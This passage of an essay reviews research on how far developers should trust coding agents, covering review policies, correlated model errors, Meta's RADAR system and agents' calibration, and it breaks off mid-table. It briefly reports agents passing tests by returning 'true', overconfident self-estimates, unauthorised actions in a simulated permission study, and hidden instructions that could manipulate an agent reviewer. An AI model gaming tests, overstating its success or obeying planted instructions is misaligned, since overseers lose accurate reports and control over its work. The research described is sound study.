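In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) saw professionals make the same mistake. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a coding task with Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it (according to one passage of the paper, 12 of the 14 didn't mention it). Only two found security problems that the task description hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the new code took the user's identity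 from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it identified one he hadn't thought of.

The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were happy with code with unaddressed flaws. In the interviews, most participants had rated their trust in AI at a cautious 4 to 7 out of 10. Yet they trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally, so their trust had little of what Lee and See called specificity. At least one participant said he wouldn't have accepted the same result at his real job, and others may also have taken less care because nothing was at stake.

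The study found no sign that experience made a difference, but it was unlikely to detect one because only two people succeeded and nobody had more than five years' experience. The researchers attribute the two successes to specific knowledge or a habit of asking about security, which is plausible but based on only those two cases.

### Trusting the agent where checking is hardest

The most worrying of the four shortcuts is trusting an agent because the work is unfamiliar. One developer in the Microsoft study described his reaction when an agent used a library he didn't know: "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit".

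Reading every line is less of a safeguard when the developer is new to the language. They can follow the general logic but may not know the language's pitfalls. In Go, for instance, a program can crash if two requests write to the same ordinary map (a table of keys and values) at once, yet the line that writes to it looks harmless.

Suppose a developer catches 70 per cent of an agent's faulty changes in a language she knows well and 20 per cent in one she doesn't. If the agent gets 80 out of 100 changes right in both, she will miss 6 faulty changes in the familiar language and 16 in the unfamiliar one. For her to miss only 6 in the unfamiliar language, the agent would have to get 92.5 per cent of its changes right. It might be that accurate in a popular language with plenty of public code to learn from, but the fact that she doesn't know the language is no evidence that it is.

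Using an agent for unfamiliar work can still be sensible. Her own first attempt at Go might well be worse than the agent's, and learning the language properly could take months. The mistake is to check the agent's work less because checking is hard. This seems to be common, as O'Brien and colleagues also cite research showing that people rely on AI more when its output is hard to check.

Not everyone defers in this way. In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, 19 of 20 participants said they built their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. The twentieth had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check how the project behaved but not its code. To build their understanding, 15 of the 20 asked AI for explanations, while only six consulted documentation or other references. If the same model explains a library and then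 writes code for it, one error can appear in both, and the code will look right to the person who has just read the explanation.

Familiarity can also increase trust. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that developers with recent experience of a language are more likely to trust AI suggestions in it. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) may reconcile the findings. It found that developers accepted suggestions more readily on tasks they knew very well or hardly at all, and were most sceptical in between. An acceptance rate therefore doesn't distinguish developers who can see that the code is right from those who know too little to see that it is wrong.

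### When two agents agree

Another participant in the Microsoft study gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Similar answers are weaker evidence of correctness if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail on the same tasks, both are wrong on 10 per cent. The table assumes that the agents give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

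| Overlap between the agents' errors | Both wrong | Agents agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Half of each agent's errors coincide | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| All errors coincide | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the second agent adds nothing, because the developer would have been wrong just as often with one agent. Agreement is also most common in that row, so two agents that nearly always agree may be less useful than two that sometimes disagree. If the agents tend to make different mistakes, they will disagree more often, and their agreement will be better evidence that they are right than the table suggests.

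In practice, coding agents' errors overlap a good deal. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defence program. Five agent systems running various models produced 48 versions that passed 200 initial tests. The researchers then ran each version on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that enclosed them. There were 158 pairs of versions from different agent systems in which both versions had failures, and 87 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

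Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is weaker evidence for asking several agents than it seems, because one bad version had 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for one version would have been about 173. Voting is much better at removing one agent's unusual mistake than a mistake that most of them share.

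*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions gave 44 per cent of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and only 24 per cent when all five came from the same model. Solutions were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. These are the cases developers are most likely to forget to check.

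Most of those models are now old, but newer ones won't necessarily err more independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between accurate models, and between models from the same company. Two agents given the same prompt may also misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because when a task has only one right answer, at least one of the agents must be wrong and the developer knows where to look.

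### Colleagues and other sources

Documentation and colleagues can correct an agent's mistakes because they don't depend on the agent, but developers may be consulting them less. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries about their use of AI language models. Most would not put AI-written code into production without human review, but about half said they often or very often turned to AI before documentation or discussions with peers.

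When asked how they would manage a day without AI, 45 participants expected to work more slowly or with more effort, and 35 expected little or no effect. Another 19 gave answers that the researchers classed as over-reliance, such as waiting until the AI was available again. Over-reliance here covers more than accepting work that should have been checked. A developer who asks an AI first and then checks its answer against the documentation isn't over-relying on it in that narrower sense, but one who never opens the documentation has lost a way to catch the AI's mistakes.

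The sample doesn't represent the profession, and participants may have exaggerated in their multiple-choice answers. On most of the ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, more than half chose "often" or "very often", but their written answers rarely described any loss of control. If they exaggerated on those questions, they may also have done so when asked about documentation and peers.

Colleagues also influence trust directly. *What Needs Attention?* (2025) cites earlier research that found that shared experiences and support help shape developers' trust in AI. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) adds managers' support to these influences, though it notes that orders from managers don't guarantee that people will adopt a tool.

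A colleague's experience can be good evidence if it is specific. "It fixed the payment tests last week, but I had to correct how it rounded prices" describes a task, a result and a fault, all from the same project. "It's amazing" mostly conveys enthusiasm, and team members who repeat it to one another may become confident without anyone having checked much. A manager's encouragement is even weaker evidence, because a manager can support a tool for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code. *Mapping the Trust Terrain* also lists a polished interface as a source of trust, and this is weak evidence for the same reason.

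Colleagues are more useful when they examine the work itself. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed engineers at two points in time, and participants described checking AI output as a team. A colleague who knows Go could spot the unsafe map that a newcomer would miss.

### Expecting tools to be predictable

Some developers distrust agents because they are used to tools that do the same thing every time. Stack Overflow's opinion piece *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* argues that people come to trust an editor or a compiler by learning over time what it will do, and that agents undermine this because their output varies and their makers keep changing them.

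Developers have good reason not to treat an agent like a compiler. A developer who has seen a script work for six years has strong evidence that it will work tomorrow, and she would gain little by replacing it with an agent. An agent that has succeeded at a task many times may still fail on the next attempt, and a new model may succeed and fail on different tasks from the old one.

Variation in an agent's output is, by itself, a poor sign that its code is wrong. An agent may write a function differently on two days and get it right both times. It may also make the same mistake every time, in which case its consistency would be misleading. Developers need to know whether correctness varies, and they can find out only by running the same checks on each version. A developer who rejects every tool whose output varies will avoid some faulty code, but will also turn down good code that she could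 have tested in a few minutes.

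## Which policy fits best: distrust, broad reliance or graduated trust?

A team can refuse agents' code or check all of it (distrust), accept it without anyone reading it (broad reliance), or choose between these according to the risk of each task (graduated trust). Graduated trust suits agents best, because some of their faults do far more harm than others. But it works only if the team can recognise risky tasks beforehand. If it often can't, checking everything may be the better policy.

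### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the work is faulty, *d* is the chance that the check finds the fault, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it and *c* is the cost of the check. Trust in the agent affects only *p*, so two developers who trust it equally may be right to check different amounts of its work.

Suppose an online shop gives an agent 100 tasks. Ninety-five are routine, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $200. The other five are high-stakes, such as changes to the code that charges customers' cards, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $50,000. A check costs $20 for a routine task and $100 for a high-stakes one, and finds 70 per cent of faults.

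Checking a routine task saves an average of $7 (0.05 × 0.7 × $200), so it isn't worth the $20 it costs. Checking a high-stakes task saves $700, although these tasks are less often faulty. The table shows the expected cost of each policy for all 100 tasks.

| Policy | Checks | Routine faults | High-stakes faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | $2,400 | $285 | $1,500 | $4,185 |
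| Check nothing | $0 | $950 | $5,000 | $5,950 |
| Check only high-stakes tasks | $500 | $950 | $1,500 | $2,950 |
| The same, but mistake three of the five for routine tasks | $200 | $950 | $3,600 | $4,750 |

The graduated policy is the cheapest if the shop recognises all five high-stakes tasks. Each one the shop mistakes for routine adds $600, because skipping the check saves $100 but loses the $700 the check was worth. With two such mistakes, the policy costs $4,150, barely less than checking everything, and with three it costs more.

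The opposite mistake, giving a routine task the $100 check, is much cheaper because it wastes only $93. A graduated policy should therefore treat doubtful cases as risky. The shop should give the $100 check to any task with more than about a 13 per cent chance of being high-stakes.

The rule also depends on who bears the loss. A reviewer who won't have to repair the checkout may use a much smaller *L* than the shop would. For that reviewer, skimming a change can be what *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls a rational response.

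### The case for distrust

Agents' code can contain bugs that are hard to spot, and people understand code better when they have written it themselves. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes a senior engineer who was so impressed by Claude Code that he stopped writing code himself. Features he built with it then crashed his employer's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He went back to writing most of his code by hand, which he called "the only way to properly understand it".

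One engineer's experience can't show how often this happens. He still uses AI for tests and throwaway scripts, so he practises a strict form of graduated trust. Tests are an odd choice, because a weak test can hide faults in the code he writes himself.

Some open-source projects refuse all AI-written code. In November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including the browser engine Servo and the photo manager Immich. Members of Codeberg, a non-profit alternative to GitHub, voted in July to stop hosting software that is "mostly" AI-generated (Sneddon, 2026, *Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code*).

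Bans are unusual among projects that have a policy on AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 such policies, most of them from popular GitHub projects, and found that 83.3 per cent permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9 per cent forbade it. Projects that permit it often set conditions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) analysed 118 policies and found that 74 per cent required a person to be involved in the contribution.

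An open-source maintainer has a better reason than an employer to refuse agents' code. A stranger can generate a patch in minutes, but the maintainer has to spend time reviewing it and may not need it. Refusing it saves that time and loses only the value of the patch. The practitioners surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* preferred a conditional rule, under which a change is reviewed if it has a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence that it works and a person who answers for it. That would keep more of the good patches than refusing them all, though someone still has to decide whether each one qualifies.

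For an employer, refusing agents is expensive, because people make mistakes too. Suppose the shop's own developers would introduce half as many faults as the agent, and the shop checked only their high-stakes work. Faults and checks would cost $1,725, instead of $2,950 with the agent. Refusing the agent would save money only if writing the code by hand cost less than about $12 extra per task, or a few minutes of a developer's time. The saving on faults and checks is much larger for high-stakes tasks, at $150 each, so it might make sense for the shop to write its payment code by hand and leave the rest to the agent.

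Checking everything avoids the losses that come from refusing to use agents, but it wears reviewers out. The table assumes that reviewers find 70 per cent of faults however many checks they make, yet people become less vigilant over long runs of approvals. If checking all 100 tasks cut the detection rate below about 40 per cent, it would be worse than checking nothing. Checking only the high-stakes tasks would still be better than checking nothing as long as reviewers found more than 10 per cent of the faults.

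Practitioners describe the same problem. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, built a theory from blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. In these accounts, heavier workloads lead to shallower reviews, requiring human approval for every change slows review down, and requiring it only for risky changes speeds review up. The accounts may differ from what happened on the writers' teams.

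### The case for broad reliance

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring people to review most code. Reviews take 10 to 15 per cent of developers' time at large organisations and can delay a change by more than a day. He also cites research at Microsoft which concluded that reviews seldom find deep bugs. He expects people to approve an agent's code because it looks right and the tests pass, so human review would slow the team down while giving only the appearance of safety.

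His criticism of human review is largely sound, but it doesn't show that agents review code well. Much of his evidence is about how well they write fixes, including scores on SWE-bench, a flawed benchmark. He suggests having several independent agents review each change and requiring them to agree, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from different models together found only 56.7 per cent of the errors the researcher had planted.

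Monperrus also acknowledges that someone could hide instructions in a change to manipulate the agent reviewing it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so his proposal amounts to graduated trust with a large category of code that no human reviews.

A team at StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, went further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) sets out rules that forbid people to write or review code. He says that in October 2024, agents working on long tasks began to "compound correctness rather than error".

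The team still tests the software, although people don't read the code. Its agents had passed narrow tests by writing code that simply returned "true", so the team wrote scenarios describing what a user should be able to do. It often kept these outside the codebase, where the agents couldn't rewrite them. The team runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, and estimates how many of the results would satisfy a user. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) compares this to aggressive testing by an outside quality assurance team.

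That much testing is expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy doesn't report how often the software fails, so the account shows that a team can work this way but not how safe the results are.

Accountability is another problem. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) notes that the law assumes somebody looked at the work, but at StrongDM nobody did. If a reviewer approves code without reading it, a court has someone to hold responsible, but the code is no safer. Concern about accountability is therefore a stronger argument for reviewing important code carefully than for requiring someone to approve every change.

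Open-source developers seem to have become less willing to merge agents' code without reading it. Agarwal, Miller and their co-authors found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 14 per cent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. This doesn't show that independent checking rose as much, because for 40.1 per cent of agents' pull requests the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent.

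### Do small errors accumulate?

Broad reliance would be harder to defend if small faults made later work slower or less reliable. In the example, each routine fault costs $200 once. If it also confused the next agent and delayed later changes, bringing the total loss above about $570, checking routine tasks would save money. The open-source projects that grew more complex after adopting agents suggest that faults can affect later work in this way, at least with older models. McCarthy's claim about compounding correctness is no better evidence about current models, because he gives no measurements.

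Errors can also spread within a single task. V and colleagues give the example of one agent handing a design to another. An assumption that was harmless during planning becomes hard to change once the second agent has written code that depends on it. Checking the design before the second agent starts coding may therefore save more work than checking the finished code.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of checks with 48 people, who monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. The researchers used a model to time requests for confirmation, balancing the time each check took against the time needed to redo faulty work. People finished 13.54 per cent faster with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent preferred them. The tasks didn't involve coding, and the checks were timed to minimise time rather than harm.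 Still, the result is a reason to place a few checks before the steps that would be hardest to redo.

### Proposals for graded autonomy

Levels of automation are much older than coding agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a team can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes the same distinction and sets out levels from "hands on" to "mind off".

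Other proposals set out when an agent should move between levels. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains autonomy one skill at a time, and each promotion needs both evidence of competence and a person's approval. Demotion is automatic if quality falls. *Soei* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents, with five levels from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent would lose a level if, for example, a model upgrade made its results worse. Making demotion easier than promotion is sensible because, in the shop's example, a missed high-stakes task costs more than six times as much as an unnecessary check.

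The most detailed proposal is for banks and other regulated businesses. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) sorts tasks by whether regulators require human oversight, how directly the code affects customers, whether the team can reverse the change and whether the task involves personal data.

| Tier | Example | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Lower the threshold for approving a loan | Approves the approach, then the release |
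| Customer-facing | Add a date filter to a banking app | Approves the release |
| Internal | Make a build system retry after a failure | Nothing beforehand, unless monitoring finds a problem later |

When the classification is uncertain, a task is supposed to go to the strictest tier. Kang acknowledges that this doesn't help if the classification is confident but wrong. His published procedure also sends customer-facing changes to the middle tier before it considers uncertainty or connections to other code. A customer-facing change that directly affects loan approval would therefore go to the middle tier, while an internal change with the same connection would go to the strictest. Reordering the steps would fix this.

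Even with a well-ordered procedure, developers can misjudge a task that looks harmless. In Kang's scheme, adding a field to an internal log belongs in the lowest tier. But models in Veracode's tests rarely avoided log injection, a vulnerability that can let an attacker forge log entries. Whether the change is safe depends on where the new field's contents come from, which the task description may not mention.

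The conditions for relaxing oversight also look too weak. Kang would let a type of task move to a more lenient tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, provided there were also no anomalies and few rejections, and compliance staff approved. An agent that made a visible mistake in 5 per cent of deployments would still have a 36 per cent chance of 20 clean ones in a row (0.95²⁰). With a 2 per cent fault rate, like that of the shop's high-stakes tasks, the chance would be 67 per cent.

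Kang estimates that his system would preserve 84 to 97 per cent of the speed of unsupervised agents. He calculated this range from assumed speeds and assumed shares of tasks in each tier, so its accuracy depends on those assumptions.

### Graduated trust at Meta

Meta has used a graduated policy on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that lets some changes enter the company's code without human review. Changes per developer had risen by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that people reviewed within a day was falling.

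At Meta, most AI-generated changes must pass fixed safety rules, a risk score and a review by an AI model. Meta also considers the record of each type of automated task. For one of its main tools, a type qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in 60 days and developers have seldom reverted or rejected its changes. Daily limits also apply, and each approved change waits for a time so that a person can stop it.

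RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, meaning that it added them to the code. Developers reverted the reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and the reviewed changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These rates include about 200,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't land, some of which may never have entered the code. Even if the landed changes caused all the incidents, they did so at about a thirty-first of the rate of other changes.

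The comparison shows that Meta can identify safe changes, but it does not show that skipping human review was harmless. RADAR selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer incidents whether or not a person reviews them. By Meta's figures, the 10 per cent of changes that its risk score rates riskiest include 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. These changes are therefore more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, before accounting for any difference in review. Meta could have measured the effect of skipping human review by sending a random half of the qualifying changes to human reviewers.

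Meta also relaxed its limit to let changes in the safer half of the risk scores qualify, instead of only the safest quarter. It reports no loss of safety, but gives incident rates only for the whole period, so a modest rise after the limit changed could have gone unnoticed.

A risk score that catches 60 per cent of dangerous changes is useful, but at that rate it would recognise only three of the shop's five high-stakes tasks. The graduated policy would then cost $4,150 even without any false alarms, almost as much as checking everything. RADAR is more cautious than that because it usually sends at least half of all changes to people, and its AI reviewer can reject some of the others.

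### A trial of three permission policies

No published trial appears to have compared distrust, broad reliance and graduated trust on real coding work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closest, with an experiment on a simulated agent that handled email, travel and purchases. None of the 113 participants worked in software. One group judged every action, and a second judged only the 10 actions that a model flagged as risky. A third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

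| Who decided what needed approval | Prompts per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since every action did | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants who wrote their own rules blocked reliably fewer unauthorised actions than those who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved 67 per cent of the unauthorised actions they saw, a much larger share than the group that reviewed everything. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once the study counted the time spent writing them.

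The group with the model saw eight fewer prompts and blocked nearly as many unauthorised actions as the group that judged everything, though the study wasn't designed to show that the two were equally safe. This group had the advantage of a model that recognised risk almost ideally, since it sent all seven unauthorised actions to people. The participants' rules were based only on the kind of action, so they couldn't distinguish paying for a requested taxi from buying an unrequested lounge pass. A rule that sends every database change to a reviewer could have the same weakness.

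The study's assignment to groups was only partly random, because its author later recruited extra people for the group that wrote rules. Professional developers might also write better rules for code than these participants did for their email.

### New models change the odds

A policy based on an agent's past faults may go out of date with the next model. In the shop's example, though, fault rates would have to change a great deal to alter which tasks are worth checking. High-stakes tasks would remain worth checking unless their fault rate fell from 2 per cent to below 0.3 per cent, and routine tasks would become worth checking only if theirs rose from 5 per cent to above 14 per cent.

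A team will find it harder to adjust its trust if a new model fails on different kinds of task from the last one. The potential harm from a mistake changes less, because an error in the payment code costs a shop about as much whichever model made it. So a team that grades tasks mainly by potential harm and by how easily it could undo a mistake will have less to revise after each release than one that relies on a list of things the last model did badly.

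New models can also make checks much cheaper. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), 270 code reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $23.30, or about 9 cents each. Suppose such a reviewer found 56.7 per cent of faults in the shop's routine tasks but raised a false alarm on one sound change in ten, and each alarm took $20 of a developer's time to investigate. It would still save about $3 per task. If an AI reviewed all the routine changes and people checked the high-stakes ones, the shop's total cost would fall from $2,950 to about $2,650.

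## Can an agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A developer who can't check everything would benefit from an agent that pointed out its own doubtful work. Agents can estimate how likely their code is to succeed, but in experiments from late 2025 and 2026 these estimates were usually too high. Some still separated good work from bad fairly well, which matters more than the exact probabilities to someone deciding what to check.

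### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes code one token (a word, a symbol or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software can combine the probabilities of the chosen tokens into one figure for the whole output, and the result depends heavily on the formula. If a piece of code has 100 tokens with a probability of 99 per cent each, their average is 99 per cent, while their product, the probability of that exact sequence, is 37 per cent. Neither figure is the probability that the code works, because a model may give a low probability to each of a dozen good variable names and a high probability to a common mistake.

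A simpler method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, as a percentage. This is possible even if the model's maker hides the token probabilities. Software can also run the same task several times and measure how much the attempts agree. Agreement is easy to measure when the answer is a number, but harder for code because two correct programs may look completely different. Several attempts may also share a mistake.

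A separate model can also grade the work. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a grader that compares possible next actions while an agent is fixing a bug. With the grader, the model MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 75.5 per cent without it, and total costs rose by 9 per cent. The grader examined 3.4 per cent of the agent's steps, because grading every step cost much more without consistently improving the results. The gain is about nine problems out of 500 on a flawed benchmark, so it is weak evidence that such graders would help much in everyday work.

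### Two agents with perfect calibration

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from actual success. Researchers sort outputs into groups with similar confidence and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct outputs. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) × |share correct in group *i* − average confidence in group *i*|

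where *nᵢ* is the number of outputs in group *i* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all outputs, where *p* is the confidence in an output and *y* is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose two agents each do 100 tasks and get 80 right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80% on every task | 95% on 80 tasks, 20% on the other 20 |
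| Correct | 80 of 100 | 76 of the 80, 4 of the 20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Faults found by perfectly checking the 20 least certain tasks | About 4 | 16 |

For Agent A, each correct task adds 0.2² to the Brier total and each faulty one adds 0.8², for a total of 16 over 100 tasks. For Agent B, the 80 confident answers add 3.8 and the 20 doubtful ones add 3.2, for a total of 7. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but the developer can use Agent B's figures to decide which tasks to check, whereas with Agent A she has to choose at random.

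This difference can save money. Suppose each fault costs an online shop $200, and a $20 check catches a fault 70 per cent of the time. With Agent A, every task has a 20 per cent chance of a fault, so the shop should check all 100, and the checks and missed faults would cost $3,200 in total. With Agent B, the shop should check only the 20 doubtful tasks, and the total would be $2,160.

Researchers often measure discrimination separately, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Agent A scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and Agent B scores 0.875.

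### Correcting overconfident models

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* that three earlier code models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, were poorly calibrated without correction. They tested all three on writing functions and completing lines of code, and GPT-3.5 and Codex on repairing bugs as well. Only 52 per cent of completed lines with an average token probability above 90 per cent passed their tests.

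They then applied Platt scaling, which uses past results to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a more realistic probability. The average calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but part of this improvement does not help identify likely mistakes. Where raw confidence had little to do with correctness, scaling moved all the figures close to the model's average success rate, so the model, like Agent A, reported nearly the same confidence every time.

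Platt scaling can't turn Agent A into Agent B, because it doesn't improve how the model ranks its outputs. It can also fail when the type of task changes. Spiess and colleagues fitted a correction to line completion and applied it to writing functions, where it did far worse than assuming the average success rate every time. The three models they tested are long out of date, but a team could have the same problem with a new agent if it fitted a correction to small bug fixes and applied it to large features.

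### Confidence inside a code editor

In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) tested Platt scaling using data on 24.8 million code suggestions shown to developers on about 760,000 devices between January and July 2025. The suggestions were in Java, Python and Kotlin, and came from JetBrains' Mellum, a small model that completes code as people type. Developers accepted 26 per cent of them.

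The researchers used the geometric mean of each suggestion's token probabilities as its confidence score. They fitted the correction on about 20,000 other examples, measuring how closely the code Mellum filled in matched the missing original. They tested whether the corrected scores predicted which suggestions developers would accept. They also tried corrections that they kept updating with each developer's own decisions.

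The table gives the results. The skill score compares the Brier score with that of a forecast that always gives the average acceptance rate. A score of 0 means no improvement on that forecast, and 1 means perfect prediction.

| Correction | Calibration error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| The same for everyone | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| Separate for each developer | 0.066 | 0.020 |
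| Separate for each developer and project | 0.068 | 0.013 |

The general correction removed more than two-thirds of the calibration error, but the corrected estimates were still slightly worse than giving every suggestion a 26 per cent chance of being accepted. Fitting a separate correction for each programming language gave no consistent benefit.

Personal corrections helped a little. Their average skill score was 0.020, less than half the 0.05 that Germany's weather service considers the minimum for a good forecast, according to Spiess and colleagues. The average was 0.024 for the most active developers and 0.009 for the least active. Scores varied so much between developers that, for many of them, the corrected predictions were probably worse than the simple average. When corrections were specific to both developer and project, the average score was −0.040 for pairs with little data, so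 these corrections would be least reliable when someone starts a new project.

Because acceptance is a poor measure of correctness, these results don't show that confidence predicts correctness as poorly as it predicts acceptance. Mellum is also much smaller than the models behind current coding agents, and it suggests short pieces of code instead of carrying out whole tasks. The study is better evidence that calibration error can fall sharply while confidence remains almost useless for choosing between suggestions.

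### What developers wanted to see

Koohestani and colleagues also worked with three professional designers, interviewed five developers and surveyed 153 more about how an editor should present confidence. The five interviewees wanted a signal that covered several lines of code at once. They said a score alone wouldn't help them decide whether to accept code, and preferred an explanation. All five wanted to set the confidence level below which a warning would appear.

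Developers in the survey saw two designs. One placed a yellow marker beside an autocompleted line, with a note suggesting review, and the other highlighted doubtful lines in a longer piece of generated code. Both received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. When asked to choose, 51 per cent of developers preferred the highlighted lines, 37 per cent the marker, and 11 per cent rejected both.

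The researchers conclude that developers prefer colours to numbers, but their evidence comes mainly from the five interviews. The survey can't support the conclusion because both designs used colour and neither showed a number. Respondents also judged still pictures, and might feel differently about yellow lines after working with them for a week.

### Highlighting the wrong code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which 30 programmers corrected three faulty programs written by Codex. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

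| Highlighting | Average time | Tests passed | Usefulness of highlights (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 min | 38% | – |
| Least probable tokens | 9.6 min | 30% | 2.9 |
| Likely edits | 8.6 min | 50% | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit. Many of the highlights fell on correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and one programmer ignored them all as noise. People worked reliably faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference could be chance, as could the differences in tests passed. The experiment probably understates the time saved, because it had a ten-minute limit, which 70 per cent of participants reached in each of the other two conditions, against 44 per cent with likely edits highlighted.

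But the highlights of likely edits were close to an answer key, because other programmers had corrected the same three programs and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of six had changed. A code editor would have to predict such edits in code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' past edits, which seems feasible, though its highlights would be less accurate than these. The experiment shows that good highlights may save time, but that token probabilities don't produce good highlights.

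### Predicting success on longer tasks

Coding agents' tasks take many steps, so a useful estimate of an agent's chance of success has to cover the whole task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut had ten models work on 499 SWE-bench Verified problems and, after every action, estimate their chance of success. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length before answering were no better at estimating their chances than the others.

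They also tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model small programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and let it see how its earlier jobs had turned out. They chose the jobs so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the offers and began to make a profit, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. Sonnet's profits rose because it became more cautious; it did not get better at telling which jobs it could do.

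Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test with newer models on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. In a variant of the final estimate, they told the estimating copy to look for bugs first.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
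|---|---|---|---|---|
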